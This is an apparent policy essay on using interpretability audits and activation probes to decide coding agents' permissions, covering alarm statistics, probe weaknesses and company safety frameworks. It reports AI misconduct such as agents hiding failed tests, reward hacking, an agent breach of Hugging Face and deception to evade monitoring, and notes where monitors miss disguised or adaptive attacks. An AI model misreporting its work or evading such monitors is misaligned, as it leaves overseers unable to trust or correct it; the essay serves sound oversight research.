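Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when an agent leaves failed tests out of its reports. Suppressing the feature stops the omissions, strengthening it causes omissions in new tasks, and doing the same to random features has neither effect. This evidence confirms the fault, and the developer can restrict the agent without knowing how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. But requiring approval will do little good if reviewers rely on the agent's own reports, so they should read the original test results.

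A feature that nobody has tested by intervention could have an innocent explanation. For example, a feature that researchers have labelled "concealment" might respond to any code that hides passwords on a screen, which is normal. Postponing the extension does little harm while they test the feature. The developer should set a deadline, such as two weeks, and decide beforehand what to do if the tests are inconclusive. Otherwise the developer could hold the agent back indefinitely over an unexplained feature, or everyone could forget about the feature.

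An audit is validated if the developer has measured its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on faults planted in models similar to this one, including kinds of fault not used to build the audit. In the earlier example, a clean result justified a permission whose possible loss was 100 times its benefit, but not one where the ratio was 1,000. The agent could therefore merge changes to a page layout but not to the code that handles payments. The developer should not reduce monitoring at the same time, because the loss estimate assumed that someone would notice a bad change fairly quickly. With weaker monitoring, that estimate would be too low.

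If an audit method hasn't been validated, we don't know how much evidence a clean result provides, so the result doesn't justify changing permissions or monitoring. The developer may still learn something from what the auditors saw, such as which tasks to test next.

### Why restricting takes less evidence than expanding

The rows differ partly because error rates affect alarms and clean results differently. In the earlier example, an alarm multiplied the odds of a fault by 7, and a clean result divided them by 3. If the auditors cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent without losing sensitivity, an alarm would multiply the odds by 70, but a clean result would divide them by only 3.3. For a clean result to divide the odds by 70, the audit would need a sensitivity of about 98.6 per cent.

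Auditors can usually measure how often a test flags sound agents, and they can follow up an alarm with an intervention. Sensitivity, the share of faulty agents that the test catches, is harder to establish because it depends on faults that nobody has seen. A clean result is therefore only as strong as the estimate of sensitivity.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on its direction. If the developer wrongly returns the agent to rung 2, programmers spend time approving good changes, but the developer can reverse the decision the next day. If the developer wrongly moves the agent to rung 4, customer data may leak before anyone notices.

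Restricting an agent after a false alarm still gives up some benefit. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, 980 of the 1,120 alarms were about sound agents. If the permission provides a benefit of 1 unit a year for each sound agent, withdrawing it after every alarm would give up 980 units a year and avoid the losses from 140 faulty agents. If each faulty agent would cause a loss of 100 units, the restriction avoids a loss of 14,000 and is well worthwhile. If the loss would be only 5 units, the restriction avoids 700 and leaves the developer worse off overall. When a permission has so little at stake, an alarm should lead to more testing but not to a restriction.

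False alarms cause a much smaller loss if the developer responds to them with temporary restrictions. If investigators could clear every sound agent within two weeks, the loss from the 980 false alarms would be about 38 units instead of 980. Real investigators would take longer over some agents and wrongly judge others to be unsound. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the blue team still suspected two of the three sound models after 240 hours.

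If findings can only take permissions away, the team that builds the agent has good reason to commission few audits and not to look very hard. To counter this, the developer could run audits on a fixed schedule that the team doesn't control. It could also extend permissions modestly after a validated clean result, as in the third row of the mapping, so that the team has something to gain from an audit.

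### Probes that watch a model while it runs

An audit before release can't cover everything an agent will do later, but a probe can monitor the model's activations during use. Activations are numbers the model already computes to produce each token. The monitoring software copies some of them to the probe, which returns a score, and a score above a threshold triggers a response.

The response depends on how the developer connects the probe. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop the model mid-output, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. The developer also chooses whether the model continues ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed") if an inline probe breaks down or takes too long. For the coding agent, an asynchronous probe may be enough when colleagues can restore the old code. An action that nobody can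 undo, such as sending data outside the company, calls for an inline probe that fails closed.

The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the transcript. It needs no access to activations, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), says that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the running cost. They developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and estimate that these cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model for the same task. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

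The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so one harmful request barely changes the result when the prompt has hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The team's preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the prompt as text and an instruction to classify it.

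| | Linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| False alarms, short coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

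The preferred probe handled long prompts well but missed many more of the disguised attacks than the language model did. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to the language model, the combination had a lower estimated error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

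Anthropic has developed a similar arrangement. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first stage that uses little computation passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them, so it can flag more traffic without annoying many users. This design, along with newer models and other improvements, reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 before the researchers added probes. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both companies now use systems that start with a probe.

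Agents produce long records that mix harmless and harmful steps, so a monitor also has to find the harmful ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to do this at the AI company Reflection AI. They divided agents' transcripts into more than a million labelled pieces, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token reflects what came before.

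Each monitor's threshold was set so that it would flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful pieces in new transcripts, while Kimi K3, working from the text, caught 72.7 per cent. Some of this gap probably arose because the probe was trained specifically on cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. On single requests outside an agent's work, text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

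The probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8 per cent with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's hardware. The reduction was 0.6 per cent when the probe had an extra processor of its own. A probe that adds almost no computation can therefore still cause some delay, because the system has to wait for the score before it releases each token.

All of these systems look mainly for people misusing a model. Decisions about autonomy also require monitors that catch a model misbehaving on its own, and there is less evidence for those. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used activations to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective. The models were versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen that researchers had trained on examples of reward hacking. According to Alfano and colleagues, making a probe robust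 to a model that deliberately evades it is an open problem.

OpenAI provides the clearest example of live monitoring of a model's own conduct, and it expanded its system after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every token and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

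OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever its Astra models use tools, so the duty is tied to a model's capability. Work now stops by default if an alarm is unresolved. The monitoring also takes much more computing power than a probe alone, presumably because the investigators are large models. OpenAI estimates the overhead at about 20 per cent of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. The company did not publish the system's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much autonomy it would justify giving the models.

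### How many alarms people would have to check

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose copies of the coding agent take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A probe with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would catch nine of the ten. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

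If a person needed two minutes to check each alarm, checking the day's alarms would take about 334 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. The table compares this arrangement with some alternatives. The error rates are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone (90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms) | 9 | 10,000 | 334 |
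| Probe with a stricter threshold (60%, 0.01%) | 6 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Probe, then a language model that confirms 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones | 8.1 | 100 | 3.6 |
| The same, but the language model confirms 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 2,000 | 67 |

A stricter threshold makes the workload manageable but misses four harmful actions a day instead of one. Adding a language model saves nearly as much time and misses fewer harmful actions, and the model reads only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions. The last row shows the risk of assuming that the two stages make separate mistakes. Harmless actions that trigger the probe, such as legitimate security work, may also look suspicious to the language model when it reads the transcript.

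The developer can also work out the maximum false-alarm rate from the number of reviewers available. Ten reviewers who each check 30 alarms an hour for eight hours can handle 2,400 a day. If the AI takes a million actions a day, the combined system's false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.24 per cent. If the number of actions doubles without more reviewers, that maximum halves.

False alarms also add up when an agent attempts a task several times, as they do over the turns of a long run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each of ten attempts at a sound task has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent when the attempts are independent and anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent when they aren't. The developer therefore has to measure false alarms for whole tasks as well as for single actions.

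Gao also tested whether probes could predict if an agent would obey an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool result it had just read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at a threshold chosen for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Other probes in Gao's study caught about 64 to 72 per cent of positive cases on two different tasks at the same target false-alarm rate.

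The rule of three applies to false alarms too. Gao shows that to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than 5 per cent, the developer needs at least 59 independent sound cases without a false alarm. For a 1 per cent rate the developer needs 299, and for a 0.01 per cent rate about 30,000. A busy agent produces that many actions within an hour, but actions from the same task aren't independent, and someone has to establish that they were harmless.

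None of these arrangements catches every harmful action. Used alone, the probe misses one a day, or 365 a year. That may be acceptable on rung 3 if later reviews catch most of the missed actions and colleagues can restore the code, but not on rung 4 if a single action could publish customers' data.

### When a permission should lapse

An audit result is evidence about one version of a model in one setting, so a permission that depends on it should specify when it lapses. If one of those conditions occurs, the agent should return to its previous permission level until the developer has repeated the relevant tests.

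Retraining is the clearest condition, because it can change both the model's behaviour and the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then tested them unchanged after the models had been through common kinds of update. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that the model should refuse.

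Quantisation, an update that stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning on new examples did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method. The probes for personal information were the most fragile and those for refusal the least. Even a small fall in AUROC could come with a large loss of sensitivity at the threshold. For the harmful-request probes, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was 0.024, but the median fall in sensitivity at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points.

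Most of the lost performance was recoverable because fine-tuning had usually moved the relevant information to a different direction in the activations without erasing it. In a smaller set of tests, Duan adjusted for the movement without new labelled examples, which repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan recommends that developers check their probes after any fine-tuning by default. Larger models and longer retraining could give different results.

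A repaired probe shows only that the detector works again. The developer would still need to repeat the audit of the agent itself.

A developer may need to end a permission when an agent gets a new tool, even if nothing inside the model has changed. Suppose the developer lets the agent send emails. The audit's estimate of the probability of a fault may still be correct, but a faulty agent could now do much more harm, so that probability may no longer be low enough. The developer could keep the agent's other permissions and require approval for every email until it has tested the agent with the new tool.

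A new context can change both the model's behaviour and a detector's error rates. In Gao's test of the agent that read hidden instructions, thresholds chosen to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 19 to 20 per cent on new tasks. Alfano and colleagues found that thresholds that flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless transcripts in their main test flagged only 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. An error rate measured on one kind of work may therefore be wrong by a factor of two or ten on another.

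Changing only a model's prompt can greatly change its behaviour. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models that screen job applications. They treat readiness for use as a property of the whole system, including its prompts and permission rules. When the prompt clearly separated applicants' CVs from the employer's instructions, the models obeyed commands hidden in a CV less than 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent without this protection. Roy and colleagues tested behaviour, not internal computation, but an auditor who examined activations under one prompt would have the same reason to doubt that the results held under another.

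The developer also needs a way to notice when a probe no longer matches the model. The monitoring software can record which version of the model each probe was validated on and block the agent from running unattended on any other version. The developer can also insert known harmful test actions into a closed copy of the agent's working environment. If the probe normally catches 18 out of 20 but then catches only 10, something has changed, even if nobody has reported an update.

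An incident should also end a permission, regardless of the last audit's results. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents involving its behaviour, then built tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single steps.

Strict conditions could make a permission almost useless for a model that changes often. If the developer retrains the coding agent every two weeks and a full audit takes one week, the agent will spend half its time with reduced permissions. The developer could retrain less often or make the audit faster. It could also let the agent keep low-stakes permissions after a quick check of its probes and behaviour, and require the full audit only for permissions where a missed fault would do the most harm.

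## What do safety frameworks and laws require?

A developer that sets its own conditions for a permission can drop them. Conditions in a published policy are harder to drop quietly, and some laws now require companies to publish such a policy. None of the main company frameworks or public rules makes a permission depend on the result of an interpretability audit. Two companies have come fairly close. Anthropic planned to use interpretability when assessing its most capable models, and OpenAI requires its strongest models to run with classifiers that read their activations.

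### What company frameworks measure

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison of 12 policies, found capability thresholds in nine, protection of model weights in 11 and safeguards on deployment in all 12. It does not list interpretability as a common element.

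A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Companies can usually test for such an ability by giving the model tasks, and METR says that xAI and Magic rely especially heavily on benchmark scores. Interpretability audits mostly examine what a model tends to do, so they are relevant only where a framework covers whether a capable model might cause harm on its own initiative.

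### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The case would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would cover the model's capabilities, its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning. Interpretability evidence had an obvious place in such a case, but Anthropic did not specify what kind of evidence on alignment it would use, so a case based entirely on behavioural tests could have met the requirement.

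Anthropic removed the requirement before declaring that any model had reached the threshold. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at a new, higher threshold, but doesn't promise that it will do so itself regardless of what competitors do.

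Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways to reach the new threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If better hardware and methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

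At this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and exercises that test its auditing methods. The plan also includes security research, central records of AI development, and reports that at least one outside party reviews. The wording on interpretability doesn't require any particular finding. Anthropic notes in a footnote that this list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The interpretability commitment appears to come from a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

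Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count this threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Agents could therefore do most of a company's research, working autonomously for days at a time, before the plan to use interpretability applied.

A lower threshold comes closer to describing a coding agent on rung 4. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and conceal their actions. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports. It recommends that developers argue that their systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly affects the chance of a catastrophe. At first, the argument may rest mainly on what the models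 can't do, and later on restricted access, monitoring, code review and evidence that the models lack a tendency to deceive. Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but Anthropic does not mention it at this threshold.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the text of the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which Anthropic set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 October. Under this goal, Anthropic would assess its models' tendencies using interpretability and other methods, and would aim for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also test its assessments, probably on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

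Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the other parts of the assessment goal but only moderately confident about interpretability. One problem was that applying interpretability tools to a new model might take longer than its release schedule allowed.

Under the goal, Anthropic would assess a model before its public release if it was significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report. Internal models that posed notable new risks needed an assessment only within a reasonable period after deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, and Anthropic expected this to happen usually. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval.

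At the second approval, audit findings could be used to end a model's permission, but not to decide whether to grant it initially. A coding agent could therefore be merging changes to the company's code while auditors were still examining it. This may be reasonable if employees can undo those changes, and it lets auditors study the agent doing real work. It is riskier for an agent that helps build or test its successor, because the agent could affect that work before anyone had seen the audit results.

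Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted more time to consider which goals would be most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. A separate check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic no longer ran it routinely.

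Anthropic did not announce that the interpretability aim had failed, and nothing it published shows that the aim succeeded. It had a clearer test for a red-teaming goal that it completed at about the same time. For that goal, it had promised an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of safeguards. There was no similar test for "meaningful signal", though Anthropic could have counted the planted faults that auditors found with interpretability but missed without it, as AuditBench did.

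Anthropic's roadmap now has five dated goals, on security, misuse, internal monitoring and policy, but none on alignment. The roadmap still lists consistent alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place when AI can automate research, which the company considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The current policy mentions interpretability at a threshold that may be only months away, but the roadmap no longer includes the detailed goal behind that mention. The next Risk Report may explain more, because the policy requires these reports to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

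### OpenAI's activation monitoring and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

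OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework had one sentence on misalignment, which called for "dependable evidence" that a model at the Critical level was sufficiently aligned. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, says OpenAI had not explained how to determine this or how certain it needed to be. The second version also covers misaligned models used inside the company, and suggests several ways to show that safeguards against them work. The critique is positive about this addition but calls some of the suggested tests poor, and notes that OpenAI needs to satisfy only an unspecified selection of them. OpenAI could use interpretability findings to help show that its safeguards work, but it could also do so without them.

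In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made its new activation monitoring mandatory without waiting for the rewrite. The requirement covers tool use by Astra models and all reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI had not used this kind of monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

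Under this rule, permission to train a model or let it use tools depends on white-box monitoring. But the developer only has to run the monitor, and OpenAI has not published a minimum sensitivity for it. The findings can only restrict a model, since a month without alarms is not grounds for giving it more freedom.

Security requirements also delayed some of OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a large paused run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

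A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It expects rigorous safety cases to be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Interpretability might be especially useful for the investigations, since Anthropic's team has already used it to find out why models misbehaved.

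OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A model must pass one review before employees use it and another before the public does. During internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. The safeguards for public release must also prevent misuse by large numbers of customers.

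For decisions about autonomy, the review before employees start using a model may matter more than the review before its public release. Customers usually connect a coding agent to their own code, but inside OpenAI it might have access to research computers and the code used to train other models. A fault found only at the public release review could already have affected that work. OpenAI could ask for an interpretability audit before employees use the model, but its staged process doesn't require a particular audit result for approval.

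Outsiders may also be able to examine the internal evidence more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should improve on the six-day investigation after the Hugging Face attack if the assessors have enough time and access to run their own tests.

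### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. Its first safeguard against a model capable of such reasoning is an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning. The company recognises that the monitor will no longer be enough if models can do this reasoning without writing it down, and treats stronger safeguards as a subject for research. Interpretability could be one of them, but the framework does not make any permission depend on it.

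The framework requires a review of the safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The 2025 revision extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The scheming safety case that six outside reviewers examined was based on tests of what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do, not on evidence from its activations. This kind of argument will no longer hold once a model can pass the tests, and the company will then need evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

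### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act makes the most direct legal link between autonomy and oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and critical infrastructure but not most ordinary coding agents. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system.

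The article mentions available interpretation tools as something to consider when interpreting an output. This could encourage providers to supply local explanations, but it doesn't require an interpretability audit of the model. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust automated results too much. These two aims can conflict, since explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

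Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have separate duties under the Act, and they can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under the Code, providers can choose their evaluation methods, and release doesn't depend on an interpretability result. For monitoring after release, they should give independent evaluators access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. This could help evaluators find misbehaviour, but they would also need access to activations to run a probe.

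Providers who sign the Code must also explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A provider that relied on a deception probe could list retraining as one of these conditions. An interpretability audit needs this kind of rule for when its findings lapse, but the Code leaves providers to decide whether to include one.

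California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law doesn't require interpretability, but a developer that put an audit requirement in its framework would be legally required to meet it. The developer could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons.

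Developers therefore have some reason to keep ambitious safety goals out of the document they use to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. They think its Risk Reports contain broadly the same kind of information as the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state.

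SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is one such incident, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A probe could help investigators decide whether a model had been deceptive. But the legal definition concerns what the model did, so a suspicious feature with no associated conduct would probably not count.

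The White House accord of September 2026 voluntarily commits leading AI companies to using outside auditors. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. They could specify what access auditors should have to a model's internals, or require auditors to report the error rates of their tests. Without such requirements, two companies could both pass an outside audit even if only one let the auditors examine its model's activations.

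### Fixed thresholds and argued cases

In 2024, well before it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It did so because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic now also considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". This criticism seems fair for interpretability, since a rule written a few years ago might have required a full account of a model's circuits, which leading research teams no longer treat as their main aim.

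Another argument for flexibility is that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit the crossing. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as part of its justification for the change. Holden Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, though people could easily think they were binding. Karnofsky led the work on the new policy but was giving his own views.

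In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if a release matters enough, a company can always find an argument that convinces itself. Fixed levels were supposed to make Anthropic keep its promises even when that became difficult, or at least admit that it was breaking them. He asks who will decide whether an argument is strong, and doubts that people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI equally to judge theirs. He accepts that nobody can yet list every danger sign and that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it, but he wants more concrete requirements until there is a judge people can trust.

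Mowshowitz also complains that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer does approve relevant deployment decisions and can refuse them, but the policy sets no fixed test for the officer to apply. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on an argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

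Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky thinks it helps that a Risk Report cannot block a release by itself, because the people writing it can then be more candid. Similarly, staff may look harder for a hidden goal if finding one doesn't automatically cancel a product. However, a company could also publish an alarming interpretability result and release the product anyway. That result would not have been actionable by Orgad and colleagues' standard.

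Williams and Freund were quite critical of the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest plan is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models used only inside Anthropic. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least require its board to approve deployments above a certain capability level.

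External reviewers could make safety arguments more credible. Anthropic's rules require them to be independent experts with no financial interest in the company, and it would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. But Anthropic must get a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information. The reviewers can publish disagreements but cannot stop a deployment. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide whether safety arguments are adequate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help develop third-party reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

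Frameworks are also vague about when a developer may restore a permission it has withdrawn. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises companies for promising to reduce risks to an "acceptable level" without defining one. The main exception is the protection of model weights, for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to a published scale of security levels. The essay cites a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a higher standard for resuming work than for stopping it, but notes that this doesn't settle what that standard should be.

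Writing a fixed pass mark for interpretability audits into these frameworks would probably be premature, because nobody knows how well the audits detect faults that arise naturally. But a framework could set the procedure, for example by requiring a developer that relies on an audit to publish its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on planted faults, and to record beforehand which findings would change the developer's decision. Each safety argument should also be about a particular permission. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". An argument for letting the coding agent edit a test copy would therefore not justify giving it credentials for customers' data.

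### Where interpretability appears in each document

| Document | Is interpretability named? | Required or optional | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Not in the requirement for an affirmative case | Optional as evidence on alignment | Whether risks from a model that can automate entry-level research are acceptable |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Yes | Planned, with no particular result required | Alignment assessment at the automated-research threshold |
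| Anthropic's roadmap goal (February to October 2026) | Yes | A public goal, now retired | Assessment before major releases, or after temporary internal use |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second version | Not as a condition | Optional | Leaders' decision on safeguards and deployment |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule (August 2026) | Yes, as classifiers that read activations | Required for the training and tool use it covers | Whether to investigate or pause a model's work |
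| OpenAI's staged reviews (November 2026) | Not as a condition | Optional | Moves from research to staff use and then to release |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Not as a condition | Optional | Release, and some large-scale internal use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Interpretation tools, as an example | Human oversight required, particular tools optional | Whether a person follows, overrides or stops a high-risk system |
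| EU Code of Practice | Not as a condition | Optional | Provider's justification for accepting a model's risks |
| California's SB 53 | No | Optional, but binding if the developer's framework requires it | Developer's own risk decisions and reports to the state |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | The accord is voluntary | Outside audits of companies |

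## What has interpretability evidence changed in actual release decisions?

A company can act on an interpretability finding even when no policy requires it to. If a finding influenced a release decision, that should appear in the company's system cards or risk reports. Anthropic has published detailed versions of both, so most of the cases in this section concern its Claude models.

### Claude Opus 4: a risk report built on behaviour

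In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it, for example by tampering with safety research. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it had done, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

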